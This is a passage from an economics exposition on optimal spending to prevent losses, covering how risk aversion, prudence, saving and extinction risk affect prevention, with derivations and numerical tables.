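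$$\left\{\bar u'-\tfrac12\,[u'(B)+u'(G)]\right\}+\left(\tfrac12-p_n\right)[u'(B)-u'(G)].$$

The term in curly brackets depends on prudence. A prudent person's marginal utility is convex, so its curve lies below the straight line joining its ends. Its average is therefore less than the midpoint of its two end values, which makes the term negative. The other term depends on risk aversion, which makes $u'(B)$ larger than $u'(G)$. This term is positive if $p_n$ is below one half and negative if $p_n$ is above one half.

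At a probability of one half, the risk-aversion term vanishes and every prudent person spends less than the risk-neutral person (assuming, as before, that expected utility has a single peak). Above one half, both terms reduce spending. Below one half, risk aversion increases spending while prudence reduces it. This is why Eeckhoudt and Gollier call prudence and prevention "opponents rather than allies". Their result applies when the payment and the possible loss fall in the same period. Menegatti (2009), in *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model*, found that prudence increases spending when the loss comes later.

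Setting the whole expression to zero gives the break-even probability

$$\bar p=\frac{\bar u'-u'(G)}{u'(B)-u'(G)}.$$

A person spends more than a risk-neutral person if $p_n$ is below $\bar p$ and less if $p_n$ is above it. The value $\bar p$ is the probability threshold for risk aversion in the special case where the less risk-averse person is risk-neutral. For a prudent person, $\bar p$ is below one half because $\bar u'$ is closer to $u'(G)$ than to $u'(B)$.

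### How prudent a person can be and still spend more

Few dangers that people guard against have a probability above one half, so the conflicting case is the important one. Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, give a limit on prudence below which risk aversion wins. If $p_n$ is below one half and absolute prudence falls as wealth rises, a risk-averse person spends more than a risk-neutral one whenever

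$$-\frac{u'''(B)}{u''(B)}\le\frac{1-2p_n}{p_n\,\ell}.$$

The right side contains nothing about the person's preferences, so the same limit applies to everyone who faces the danger.

The proof imagines the loss growing from zero to its full size while $p_n$ and $G$ stay fixed. At a loss of size $y$, let $H(y)$ be the difference between benefit and cost, multiplied by $y$. Both $H$ and its slope are zero when $y=0$, and its second derivative is

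$$H''(y)=-(1-2p_n)\,u''(G-y)-p_n\,y\,u'''(G-y).$$

If $H''$ is never negative as $y$ rises to the full loss, $H$ is at least zero there, so a further dollar of prevention is worthwhile. $H''$ is non-negative as long as absolute prudence at $G-y$ is at most $(1-2p_n)/(p_n y)$. This condition is strictest at the full loss, where the person is poorest and most prudent and the limit is lowest, so it is enough to check it there.

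Li and Dionne interpret the limit as the ratio of $(1-2p_n)\ell^2$, the rate at which the variance of the loss falls as its probability falls, to $p_n\ell^3$, the average of the cubed loss. A risk-averse person gains from the lower variance, while a prudent person dislikes having less money if the loss occurs.

With power utility, the condition becomes $p_n\le 1/[2+(\gamma+1)\ell/B]$. The table compares this bound with the exact break-even probability for a person who would have 100 without the loss.

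| | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=4$ | $\gamma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 20: exact break-even | 46% | 44% | 41% | 31% |
| Loss of 20: Li and Dionne's limit | 40% | 36% | 31% | 21% |
| Loss of 90: exact break-even | 17% | 9.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Loss of 90: Li and Dionne's limit | 5.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Li and Dionne's limit is never too loose, but it is sometimes much stricter than necessary. Someone with logarithmic utility who faces a 10% chance of losing 90 falls outside the limit but still spends more than a risk-neutral person. This is a counterexample to an earlier version of the paper, in which Li and Dionne stated that their condition was both necessary and sufficient. In the revision two months later, they claim only that it is sufficient.

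They also give a simpler test for cases where relative prudence (absolute prudence times wealth) is at most 2. The condition then holds whenever $p_n$ is no more than half the share of wealth that would remain after the loss. Several economists use 2 as a benchmark, but under power utility relative prudence is 2 only when $\gamma=1$, the bottom of the range that Gollier considers reasonable, and it rises to 5 when $\gamma=4$.

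### Willingness to pay and downside risk

W. Henry Chiu reached a similar conclusion in 2000 by studying how much people would pay for a given reduction in the probability of a loss. As Peter describes the result, greater risk aversion raises this amount if the initial probability is below a threshold, and the threshold depends on the person's aversion to downside risk. For a very small reduction, a person with utility $u$ would pay

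$$\frac{\ell\,\bar u'}{p\,u'(B)+(1-p)\,u'(G)}$$

per unit of probability, while a risk-neutral person would pay $\ell$. The first amount is larger exactly when $p$ is below $\bar p$, the same break-even point as for optimal spending.

Chiu (2005), in *Degree of downside risk aversion and self-protection*, compared two people who may both be risk-averse. If small changes in prevention leave average wealth unchanged, the person with lower absolute prudence spends more. At the more prudent person's optimal spending, their marginal utility averaged over the range from $B$ to $G$ equals the probability-weighted average of its values at $B$ and $G$. The less prudent person's marginal utility is a concave transformation of the other's. When two sets of values have the same average, a concave transformation gives the more spread-out set a lower average, and the two end values are as spread out as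 possible. The less prudent person's average over the range therefore exceeds their weighted average at the ends, so another dollar of prevention is worth more to them than it costs.

The condition about average wealth is restrictive because it requires the more prudent person to spend as much as a risk-neutral person would. In 2016, Michel Denuit and co-authors dropped this condition and showed that one can split any increase in prevention into an increase in downside risk, which prudent people dislike, and a remaining change. The remaining change may be a rise in average wealth, a fall in risk or some mixture, and they distinguish five such trade-offs. A prudent person buys more prevention only if the remaining change outweighs the added downside risk.

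The household that can spend $2,000 on new wiring illustrates the split. We can insert an imaginary gamble between its situations with old and new wiring. This gamble has the same average and standard deviation as the old situation but the lower fire probability of the new one. The last two columns show the sure amount that each situation is worth to households with different degrees of risk aversion.

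| | Wealth without a fire | Wealth after a fire | Chance of a fire | Standard deviation | Worth at $\gamma=1$ | Worth at $\gamma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old wiring | $100,000 | $40,000 | 1 in 10 | $18,000 | $91,200 | $51,600 |
| Imaginary gamble | $98,800 | $26,700 | 1 in 15 | $18,000 | $90,500 | $36,000 |
| New wiring | $98,000 | $38,000 | 1 in 15 | about $15,000 | $92,000 | $51,300 |

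Moving from the old wiring to the imaginary gamble only adds downside risk, which makes both households worse off. Moving from the gamble to the new wiring brings the outcomes closer together without changing the average, which makes both better off. The household with $\gamma=1$ gains more in the second step than it lost in the first. The household with $\gamma=10$ loses over $15,000 in the first step and gains back slightly less than it lost, so it keeps the old wiring.

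### Comparing two risk-averse people

A risk-neutral benchmark doesn't help with the question of whether someone with $\gamma=4$ spends more than someone with $\gamma=2$. Peter solves this by repeating Eeckhoudt and Gollier's proof with the first person's utility in place of wealth. Let the second person's utility be $v=k(u)$, and let $p$ be the probability of loss that the first person's spending leaves. The role of $p_n$ now falls to a distorted probability,

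$$q=\frac{p\,u'(B)}{p\,u'(B)+(1-p)\,u'(G)}.$$

This is the share of the utility cost of the last dollar that comes from the bad state. It is larger than $p$ for anyone who is risk-averse.

A more risk-averse person ($k''<0$) spends less than the first person if $q$ is at least one half and $k'''$ is positive, and more if $q$ is at most one half and $k'''$ is negative. In the other cases, risk aversion and downside risk aversion conflict, and the result depends on which is stronger. Peter's threshold is always one half, unlike the one Jullien and colleagues derived, and $q$ depends only on the first person, so calculating $q$ once is enough to compare that person with a whole class of others.

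With power utility, a more risk-averse person has a positive $k'''$ if their relative risk aversion exceeds $2\gamma-1$, where $\gamma$ is the first person's. Suppose the first person has $\gamma=2$ and would have 100 without the loss and 10 with it. Then $q$, which weights the probability of loss by how badly people would need the money, reaches one half when $p$ is only about 1%. Everyone whose relative risk aversion is above 3 spends less than this person if the remaining probability is higher than that, and everyone between 2 and 3 spends more if it is lower. For a 2% chance, $q$ is 67%, which is why the person with $\gamma=4$ pays less than the one with $\gamma=2$ to prevent such a loss.

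These results concern losses of money. Peter (2021), in *A fresh look at primary prevention for health risks*, finds that when people pay to lower their chance of illness, greater risk aversion can still raise or lower spending, but greater downside risk aversion always lowers it.

### Rare disasters

For rare losses, a common approximation leads to the opposite conclusion about prudence. Economists often expand expected utility around average wealth $\mu$:

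$$E[u]\approx u(\mu)+\tfrac12\,u''(\mu)\,\sigma^2+\tfrac16\,u'''(\mu)\,m_3.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $m_3$ is the third central moment, the average cubed deviation from the mean. For a single possible loss,

$$m_3=-\ell^3\,p(1-p)(1-2p).$$

The product $p(1-p)(1-2p)$ is zero at $p=0$ and $p=\tfrac12$, and peaks between them at $p=\tfrac12(1-1/\sqrt3)$, about 21%. Below 21%, lowering the probability brings $m_3$ closer to zero, which benefits a prudent person because their $u'''$ is positive. Under the approximation, prudence and risk aversion therefore both favour preventing a rare loss.

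Skewness moves the other way. If the chance of losing 90 falls from 2% to 1%, $m_3$ improves from about −13,700 to −7,100, but skewness worsens from −6.9 to −9.8 because it divides $m_3$ by the cube of the standard deviation, which shrinks proportionally more. Li and Dionne use skewness when they describe prevention at loss probabilities below one half as a trade-off between lower variance and a more lopsided distribution. The same spending on prevention can therefore look good or bad for a prudent person, depending on the measure used.

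To find the source of the disagreement, suppose that $u'''$ is constant, so that the expansion is exact. "More prudent but equally risk-averse" is then ambiguous, because a person with a larger $u'''$ can have the same $u''$ as before at only one level of wealth. Let that level lie a fraction $\theta$ of the way down from $G$ to $B$. At the risk-neutral person's spending, benefit minus cost is

$$-u''\,\ell\left(\tfrac12-p\right)+\tfrac12\,u'''\,\ell^2\left[\tfrac13-\theta-p(1-2\theta)\right],$$

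with $u''$ measured at the chosen level. For a given person the total is the same whatever $\theta$ is, but the sign of the prudence term is not.

| Wealth level at which $u''$ stays fixed | Effect of more prudence on prevention |
|---|---|
| Wealth without the loss ($\theta=0$) | Raises it if $p$ is below 33% |
| Average wealth ($\theta=p$) | Raises it if $p$ is below 21% |
| Halfway between the two outcomes ($\theta=\tfrac12$) | Always lowers it |
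| Wealth after the loss ($\theta=1$) | Lowers it if $p$ is below 67% |

Eeckhoudt and Gollier's split corresponds to the halfway point, and the expansion around the mean uses average wealth, which is close to $G$ when the loss is rare. Raising $u'''$ while keeping $u''$ fixed near $G$ makes a person more risk-averse at all lower levels of wealth, so they have more to fear from the disaster and, unsurprisingly, spend more to prevent it. Both ways of separating prudence from risk aversion are legitimate, but the claim that prudence discourages prevention of rare losses is true only under some separations. Knowing only that someone is prudent, we can't tell whether they would spend more or less.

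With realistic utility functions, the expansion also becomes inaccurate when the loss is nearly total. Someone with $\gamma=4$ and a wealth of 100 is indifferent between facing a 2% chance of losing 90 and having 36 for certain. The expansion up to the third moment gives 91 instead of 36, because it relies on derivatives at a wealth of 98 and most of the harm occurs near 10. Only people with $\gamma$ below about 6.6 spend more than a risk-neutral person to prevent this loss, but the expansion implies that every risk-averse and prudent person does.

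Li and Dionne's test performs better here because it measures prudence at the wealth left after the loss. At a probability of 2%, people with $\gamma$ up to about 4.3 pass it, and all of them spend more than a risk-neutral person. Someone with $\gamma=10$ fails it and spends less. For rare losses, the test roughly requires the average loss, $p_n\ell$, to be no more than $B/(\gamma+1)$. If the loss would take nearly all of a person's wealth and $\gamma$ is well above 1, the exact limit on the average loss is close to $B/(\gamma-1)$.

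Li and Dionne point out that their limit on prudence becomes infinite as the probability of loss approaches zero, so everyone covered by their result spends more than a risk-neutral person once the probability is low enough. This holds for a loss of fixed size. If a 1 in 1,000 disaster would leave a person with 10 of their original 100, only someone with a $\gamma$ above 100 would spend less than a risk-neutral person, but if it would leave them with 0.1, anyone with a $\gamma$ above about 2 would spend less.

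## Paying now to prevent a later loss

In the models so far, people pay for prevention in the same period in which the loss may occur. In practice, they usually pay earlier. Menegatti and Rebessi (2010), in *On the substitution between saving and prevention*, quote three examples from Menegatti's 2009 article: a driver who takes a safe-driving course, a householder who buys an alarm and a smoker who quits. All three bear the cost now to lower the probability of a later accident, burglary or disease. The economist Charles Jones's model of AI safety spending, discussed below, has the same timing.

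Menegatti studied such cases with a model of two periods, today and tomorrow. A person has $w_1$ today and $w_2$ tomorrow, pays $e$ today and may lose $\ell$ tomorrow. They choose $e$ to maximise

$$u(w_1-e)+p(e)\,u(w_2-\ell)+(1-p(e))\,u(w_2).$$

In the two-period model, the cost of prevention reduces only today's wealth. Someone who pays for prevention and suffers the loss anyway has just as much tomorrow as someone who suffers it without paying. In the one-period model, paying would have left that person poorer after the loss, which is why prudent people disliked prevention there.

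### Why prudence now favours prevention

Write $G=w_2$ and $B=w_2-\ell$ for wealth tomorrow without and with the loss. The best level of prevention satisfies

$$-p'(e)\,[\,u(G)-u(B)\,]=u'(w_1-e).$$

Suppose a person with utility $u$ spends the same amount as a risk-neutral person, $e_n$, which leaves a loss probability of $p_n$. The benefit of the last dollar is again $\bar u'$, the average marginal utility between $B$ and $G$. Spending that dollar now reduces today's utility by $u'(c_1)$, where $c_1=w_1-e_n$ is what remains to consume today. The person therefore prefers to spend more than $e_n$ if $\bar u'$ is greater than $u'(c_1)$.

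To make the comparison, Menegatti assumed that consumption is balanced across the two periods, so that today's consumption equals tomorrow's average:

$$w_1-e_n=w_2-p_n\ell.$$

Suppose first that $p_n$ is one half, so today's consumption lies exactly midway between $B$ and $G$. The utility lost per extra unit spent on prevention is then marginal utility at the midpoint. For a prudent person, this is lower than $\bar u'$, the average marginal utility over the range, so the prudent person spends more than the risk-neutral one. In the one-period model, the utility lost per extra unit was the average of marginal utility at $B$ and $G$, which is higher than $\bar u'$, so the prudent person spent less.

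If $p_n$ is below one half, tomorrow's average wealth is above the midpoint, and so is today's consumption. Giving up a dollar today then reduces utility by less than it would at the midpoint, so risk aversion and prudence both raise spending. If $p_n$ is above one half, risk aversion lowers spending and prudence still raises it, but prudence can have the larger effect even when $p_n$ is well above one half. For example, if wealth tomorrow will be 100 or 10 and consumption is balanced, someone with $\gamma=2$ spends more than a risk-neutral person unless $p_n$ exceeds 76%. The corresponding limit in the one-period model was 9.1%.

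Neither $\bar u'$ nor $u'(c_1)$ contains the probability of loss, which affects the comparison only because Menegatti's balance condition ties today's consumption to it. Without that condition, the comparison depends on how much the person consumes today, whatever the probability. For someone with $\gamma=2$ and the same prospects of 100 or 10, the benefit exceeds the cost only if today's consumption is above about 32. A person who is poor today and expects to be rich tomorrow may therefore spend less than a risk-neutral person, even on a rare danger.

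### What changes when people can save

In Menegatti's model, people can prepare for the future only through prevention. Peter (2017), in *Optimal self-protection in two periods*, let them save as well and found that prudence goes with less prevention, as Eeckhoudt and Gollier had concluded for one period. Peter writes that for people who save, the fact that they pay for prevention upfront "turns out to be irrelevant".

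The reason follows from the two conditions for an optimum. Let $s$ be saving, $R$ the amount that each saved dollar becomes tomorrow, and $\beta$ the weight on tomorrow's utility. Wealth tomorrow is now $G=w_2+sR$ or $B=w_2+sR-\ell$. Someone who saves the best amount has

$$u'(w_1-e-s)=\beta R\,[\,p\,u'(B)+(1-p)\,u'(G)\,],$$

and someone who also spends the best amount on prevention has

$$-\beta\,p'(e)\,[\,u(G)-u(B)\,]=u'(w_1-e-s).$$

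Combining the two gives

$$-p'(e)\,[\,u(G)-u(B)\,]=R\,[\,p\,u'(B)+(1-p)\,u'(G)\,].$$

This condition is the same as in the one-period model, except for the factor $R$. A saver who spends a dollar on prevention instead of saving it has $R$ dollars less tomorrow whether or not the loss occurs, so prevention again makes the worst outcome worse.

Menegatti's balance condition also fails for prudent people, who save extra as a precaution. If interest exactly offsets impatience ($\beta R=1$), they save enough that they consume less today than they will on average tomorrow. A dollar spent on prevention then comes out of consumption that saving has already reduced.

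Menegatti and Rebessi prove that saving and prevention are substitutes. An extra dollar of saving changes the net benefit of the last dollar of prevention by

$$u''(w_1-e-s)+\beta R\,p'(e)\,[\,u'(B)-u'(G)\,].$$

Both terms are negative. The first is negative because saving leaves less to consume today, so each dollar spent on prevention takes away more utility. The second is negative because a person with more money tomorrow suffers a smaller drop in utility from the same loss, so preventing it is less valuable. Under plausible assumptions, a higher interest rate therefore raises saving and lowers prevention.

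To see how strong the effect can be, suppose a person has an income of 100 today and 100 tomorrow, with no interest or discounting, and a 2% chance of losing 90 tomorrow. The table gives the most they would pay to halve that chance. The first row repeats the one-period figures for someone with wealth of 100.

| | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=4$ | $\gamma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
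| Pays in the period of the loss | 0.90 | 2.07 | 3.51 | 2.05 | 0.74 |
| Pays a period earlier, cannot save | 0.90 | 2.28 | 8.26 | 55.0 | 83.3 |
| Pays a period earlier, can save | 0.90 | 1.90 | 3.53 | 5.28 | 3.29 |

Without saving, willingness to pay keeps rising with $\gamma$, and the most cautious person would give up five sixths of today's income to remove one percentage point of risk. With saving, it rises and then falls, as in the one-period model. Before buying any prevention, the person with $\gamma=4$ would save 21, which would leave them with 31 after a loss instead of 10 and make halving the risk far less urgent.

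Paying early thus changes the amounts in Peter's result but not its direction. A saver with $\gamma=4$ would still pay more than twice the one-period figure, because they can use today's income to soften tomorrow's loss. Menegatti's result still applies to people who cannot adjust their saving. Saving can replace prevention only if the savings are useful after the loss, so it cannot replace the prevention of extinction.

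### Risk aversion and the dislike of uneven consumption

The two-period model introduces a problem absent from the one-period model, because a single utility function now describes both a dislike of risk and a dislike of uneven consumption over time.

Suppose someone will have 50 dollars today and 100 tomorrow for certain, and can make a small, safe investment. With power utility, they invest only if each dollar given up today returns at least $2^\gamma$ dollars tomorrow, which is 2 dollars at $\gamma=1$, 4 at $\gamma=2$ and 16 at $\gamma=4$. The choice involves no risk, but it still depends on $\gamma$. So if people with different values of $\gamma$ spend different amounts on prevention, we cannot tell whether their attitudes to risk or to timing explain the difference.

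Hofmann and Peter (2016), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, studied the effect of greater curvature when it represents both traits. If people cannot save, greater curvature raises spending on prevention and on damage limitation only when today's consumption is high enough. The two kinds of spending therefore respond in the same way, unlike in the one-period model.

Hofmann and Peter's 2012 working paper contains short proofs of when greater curvature raises spending. For damage limitation, the person with greater curvature spends more if and only if the other person's consumption today is higher than it would be after the loss. If it is lower, the person with greater curvature keeps more money for today. For prevention, the two utility functions can be scaled to agree at $B$ and $G$, as in the one-period derivation, so that only the utility lost by spending today differs.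 Their marginal utilities are equal at some level of wealth between $B$ and $G$, and the person with greater curvature spends more if the other person's consumption today is above that level. For example, if wealth tomorrow will be either 100 or 10, someone with $\gamma=4$ spends more than someone with $\gamma=2$ as long as the latter consumes more than about 16 today.

Hofmann and Peter find that the one-period results hold again when people can save. Greater curvature of the utility function always raises spending on damage limitation, but raises spending on prevention only if the probability of loss is small enough. These results still don't isolate the effect of risk aversion, because the people being compared also differ in how they would spread a riskless income over time.

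Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman proposed a way to separate the traits in 1974. A person with their preferences maximises the expected value of

$$\varphi\big(u_1(c_1)+u_2(c_2)\big),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are consumption today and tomorrow, and $\varphi$ is increasing and concave. The functions $u_1$ and $u_2$ determine how the person ranks certain consumption plans. Applying $\varphi$ to the total cannot change that ranking, so two people with the same $u_1$ and $u_2$ make identical choices when nothing is uncertain. The one with the more concave $\varphi$ is more risk-averse.

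In *Comparative risk aversion in two periods*, Huber (2022) applied these preferences to both kinds of spending. The more risk-averse of two people always spends more on damage limitation, but spends more on prevention if and only if the probability of loss is below a threshold that depends on both people's preferences. Both results hold with and without saving.

The threshold returns even without saving because the problem has the same form as in one period, with lifetime utility in place of wealth. Let $U_G$ and $U_B$ be the totals $u_1+u_2$ without and with the loss. The person maximises

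$$p(e)\,\varphi(U_B)+(1-p(e))\,\varphi(U_G),$$

and a payment today lowers $U_G$ and $U_B$ by the same amount. Someone with a concave $\varphi$ minds today's sacrifice more if tomorrow also turns out badly, because they would then have gone without twice. Menegatti's model has no such effect, because it simply adds the two periods' utilities.

Huber calls the findings good news for empirical researchers, who often ignore the delay between paying for protection and benefiting from it. Huber is right about the direction of the effects, but the delay can change the threshold considerably. Take two people with logarithmic utility in each period, one with $\varphi(U)=U$ and the other with $\varphi(U)=-e^{-3U}$. In gambles over tomorrow's consumption, they behave like people with $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=4$. If tomorrow will bring 100 or 10 and they cannot save, the threshold is about 14%. If they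 can save and each has 100 left today after paying for prevention, it is about 11%. In the one-period model, the threshold for people with $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=4$ was 1.7%. A researcher who used the one-period figure would expect the more cautious person to spend less on many dangers where that person would actually spend more.

Many economists separate the traits differently. *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities* (Kimball and Weil, 1992) studies saving with *recursive preferences*. A person with these preferences first finds the certain amount they value as much as tomorrow's gamble, then weighs that amount against consumption today. One function describes their attitude to risk, and another describes their attitude to uneven consumption over time.

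Huber objects that people with such preferences may choose an option that leaves them worse off in every possible outcome. In one of Huber's simulations, people have 100 in each period, face a 30% chance of losing 50 and cannot save. As their risk aversion rises, they eventually spend more on damage limitation than would be best if the loss were certain. Once risk aversion passes 17, their spending falls again. This odd pattern disappears when people can save. These levels of risk aversion are far above the usual estimates, but the example shows that a result about "more risk-averse" people can depend on how one separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to time.

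### Choosing all three together

Saving, prevention and damage limitation all use money now to improve future prospects, so people have to consider them together. The choice is simplest when fair insurance is also available. Menegatti and Rebessi show that saving, prevention and insurance then each serve a separate purpose. People insure fully, spend as much on prevention as a risk-neutral person would, as in the one-period model, and save only to even out consumption. If insurers charge more than the fair price, the three purposes are no longer separate.

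*Precaution with multiple instruments* (Heinzel and Peter, 2023) considers people who have no such insurance and whose future income is uncertain for reasons unrelated to the loss. A prudent person who can use only one of the three tools uses more of that tool when their future income becomes riskier, provided that they dislike uneven consumption at least as much as they dislike risk. When people can use several tools, each reduces the need for the others.

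*Precautionary motives with multiple instruments* (Heinzel and Peter, 2022), an earlier version of the article, measures these effects by simulating a person with recursive preferences and a relative risk aversion of 2. The person earns $50,000 in each period and faces a 10% chance of losing $10,000 in the second. Income risk is an equal chance of gaining or losing a given share of second-period income.

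| Income risk | Prevention as the only tool | Prevention with all three | Damage limitation with all three | Saving with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $417 | $241 | $161 | $149 |
| 20% | $538 | $177 | $234 | $1,440 |
| 40% | $927 | $50 | $380 | $4,813 |

A person who can use only prevention more than doubles their spending on it as income risk rises to 40%. If the same person can use all three tools, they instead cut spending on prevention by almost four fifths and save over thirty times as much as before. Unlike prevention, saving also protects against a fall in income. If the income risk is a small chance of a very large drop, spending on prevention can fall to zero. For someone who already uses the other two tools, access to prevention is worth at most about $3 per period in these simulations.

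The dollar amounts are only illustrative. There is little evidence on how well typical protective measures work, so Heinzel and Peter chose values at which people use all three tools when income is safe. Spending on a more effective form of prevention might fall less. The simulated loss is also only a fifth of a period's income, so a person can largely cover it from savings.

The simulations also show that an observer can easily misread low spending on prevention. When people can use both saving and prevention, a risky income raises their saving by thousands of dollars but their spending on prevention by only about $40. In one such case, the person's relative prudence, on a measure adapted to recursive preferences, is about 2.7. An analyst who treated saving as fixed and tried to explain the $40 by prudence alone would estimate it at between −1.19 and 0.92, and might conclude that the person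 was not prudent. Heinzel and Peter call this error omitted-instrument bias.

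## Extinction and other losses in which money has no use

When a loss costs people money, greater risk aversion can reduce spending on prevention, because anyone who pays for prevention and suffers the loss anyway ends up even poorer. Human extinction would leave nobody to be poorer, so more risk-averse people always spend more on preventing it, however likely it is and whether or not they are prudent. This holds only if people give up nothing before the catastrophe and nobody survives it.

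### Why greater risk aversion then raises spending

Treat society as a single decision-maker with wealth $w$ per person, and let $u_D$ be its utility if it goes extinct. Money has no effect on $u_D$. Society chooses its spending $e$ to maximise

$$p(e)\,u_D+(1-p(e))\,u(w-e),$$

and at the best level of spending

$$-p'(e)\,[\,u(w-e)-u_D\,]=(1-p(e))\,u'(w-e).$$

The left side is still the benefit and the right side the cost, but people now feel the cost only if they survive, so the term $p(e)\,u'(w-e-\ell)$, for being a dollar poorer after the loss, drops out.

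Now take a more risk-averse society with utility $v=k(u)$, where $k$ is increasing and concave. Its utility after extinction is $k(u_D)$. Let $e^*$ be the first society's best level of spending, write $G=w-e^*$, and scale $k$ so that the two societies' utilities agree both at $G$ and after extinction. Both then gain equally from a lower chance of extinction. If the more risk-averse society also spends $e^*$, one more dollar changes its expected utility by

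$$(1-p)\,u'(G)\,[\,1-k'(u(G))\,].$$

The average slope of $k$ between $u_D$ and $u(G)$ is one. Since $k$ is concave, its slope at the upper end is below one. The expression is therefore positive, and the more risk-averse society spends more.

When money has no use after the loss, the derivation doesn't include the negative bad-state term that appears for money losses, so there is no probability threshold. The third derivative of utility doesn't appear either, so prudence makes no difference.

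The proof doesn't have to assume that expected utility has a single peak. If we set $u_D$ to zero, the logarithm of expected utility is $\log(1-p(e))+\log u(w-e)$. Both terms are concave as long as each further dollar of prevention achieves less than the last, so their sum has only one peak.

The same proof covers the contingency fees that Liu, Rettenmaier and Saving analysed in *Conditional payments and self-protection* (2009). The fee does not affect the client's utility after losing, $u(w-\ell)$, so this utility plays the role of $u_D$. But in practice, a lawyer who works for a contingency fee bears the cost of lost cases, and so has to charge winning clients more. Extinction involves no such surcharge, because the resources are spent whether or not prevention succeeds, and if it fails, nobody is left to bear the cost.

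A follow-up by Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues (2017), *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments*, extends the result to contests. Nicolas Treich had shown in 2010 that risk-averse and prudent contestants spend less than risk-neutral ones if everyone pays up front. With $n$ equally matched contestants, each loses with probability $1-1/n$, which is at least one half, and in that range risk aversion and prudence both discourage spending. If only the winner pays, more risk-averse contestants always spend more, even if they are not prudent. One of the 2017 paper's examples is a professional golfer whose sponsor pays all expenses in return for a share of any winnings.

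### Willingness to pay to reduce the risk of extinction

Suppose society can lower the probability of extinction from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The most it would pay, $m$, satisfies

$$(1-p_1)\,[\,u(w-m)-u_D\,]=(1-p_0)\,[\,u(w)-u_D\,].$$

Writing $q=(1-p_0)/(1-p_1)$, we can rearrange this as

$$u(w-m)=q\,u(w)+(1-q)\,u_D.$$

The right side is the expected utility of a gamble in which society keeps $w$ with probability $q$ and everyone dies otherwise. So $w-m$ is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that society values as much as the gamble, and willingness to pay is $w$ minus that amount. A more risk-averse society has a lower certainty equivalent for every gamble, so it is willing to pay more for any reduction in the risk of extinction.

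For example, suppose wealth is 100, spending can cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, and utility is $(c/100)^\rho$ with $u_D=0$. A lower $\rho$ means greater risk aversion, because relative risk aversion is $\gamma=1-\rho$. Here $q=0.98/0.99$ and

$$m=100\,\left(1-q^{1/\rho}\right),$$

which is about 1.0 for $\rho=1$, 2.0 for $\rho=0.5$ and 9.7 for $\rho=0.1$.

In this example, extinction is exactly as bad as having nothing to consume. That assumption doesn't work when $\gamma$ is 1 or more, because power utility then falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and society would give up almost everything for the smallest reduction in risk. For those values of $\gamma$, one has to choose a positive consumption level, $c_D$, that people regard as being as bad as extinction.

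If we set $c_D=10$, we can compare this case directly with the person who has 100 and faces a 2% chance of losing 90. Before anyone pays, the two dangers are equally bad at every level of risk aversion. They differ only in whether having paid makes people worse off if the loss happens. The table shows the most people would pay to halve the 2% risk.

| | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=4$ | $\gamma=10$ |
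|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivable loss that leaves 10 | 0.90 | 2.07 | 3.51 | 2.05 | 0.74 |
| Extinction, judged as bad as living on 10 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 8.33 | 55.2 | 83.3 |

At low risk aversion, the rows are nearly the same. At $\gamma=4$, people would pay 27 times as much to halve the risk of extinction as to halve the risk of the survivable loss. Treating extinction as a very large financial loss can therefore greatly understate what cautious people would pay to prevent it.

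### Irreplaceable goods

Extinction is an extreme case of losing an *irreplaceable* good, one for which the owner can buy no equivalent. Cook and Graham (1977) studied such goods in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*. Their examples include family snapshots, good health and the life of a spouse or child. They defined two money values for an irreplaceable good. Its *ransom* is the most the owner would pay to prevent its otherwise certain loss, and its *compensation* is the smallest payment that would fully make up for losing it.

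For a replaceable good, the ransom and the compensation are equal. For most irreplaceable goods, they differ because richer people would pay a higher ransom. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 100 considers losing a good as bad as losing half their wealth, however wealthy they are. The ransom is then 50, and the compensation is 100 because the person would need twice as much wealth to be as well off without the good.

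If this person could buy fair insurance against losing the good, they would buy none. The loss would make them unhappier but wouldn't make an extra dollar more useful to them, so they have no reason to pay premiums in order to have more money if it happens. Cook and Graham point out that a household's demand for life insurance on a dependent child would be negative, because the household's expenses fall if the child dies. Demand for insurance depends on how useful money is after the loss, whereas the benefit of prevention depends on how terrible the loss is.

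Cook and Graham prove that if people can move money between states at fair odds, the value of preventing the loss, per unit of probability, lies between the ransom and the compensation. In the example it is about 69, so the person would pay roughly 0.69 to lower the chance of loss by one percentage point. If death is as bad as living with a wealth of 10, someone with a wealth of 100 would pay a ransom of 90 for their life, but no compensation would be of use to them after death. The ransom is then a lower limit on the value of prevention, and there is no upper limit.

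### The value of a statistical life

Economists usually express willingness to pay for safety as the *value of a statistical life*, which is the amount people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1996) gives the example of a guardrail that lowers the risk of death by one in a million for each of a million passersby, and so saves one life on average. If each passerby would pay \$10 for it, the value of a statistical life is \$10 million. This figure describes a trade between money and very small risks, so it does not imply that anyone would be willing to die for \$10 million.

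For someone who has no use for money after death, the value is

$$\text{VSL}=\frac{u(w)-u_D}{(1-p)\,u'(w)}.$$

Prevention is then optimal when $-p'(e)\times\text{VSL}=1$, with the VSL measured at the wealth that remains after spending $e$. Society should keep spending until the last dollar buys a reduction in risk worth one dollar. The estimates below of how much to spend on AI safety rely on this link between the VSL and optimal prevention.

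The formula without the factor $1-p$ is what Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz called the *fear of ruin*. Foncel and Treich (2005), in *Fear of Ruin*, prove that one person has a greater fear of ruin than another at every level of wealth if and only if the first would always pay more to remove a risk of ruin. They also prove that a more risk-averse person always has a greater fear of ruin, but the reverse need not be true. The extinction result therefore also holds for some pairs of people whom economists cannot rank by risk aversion.

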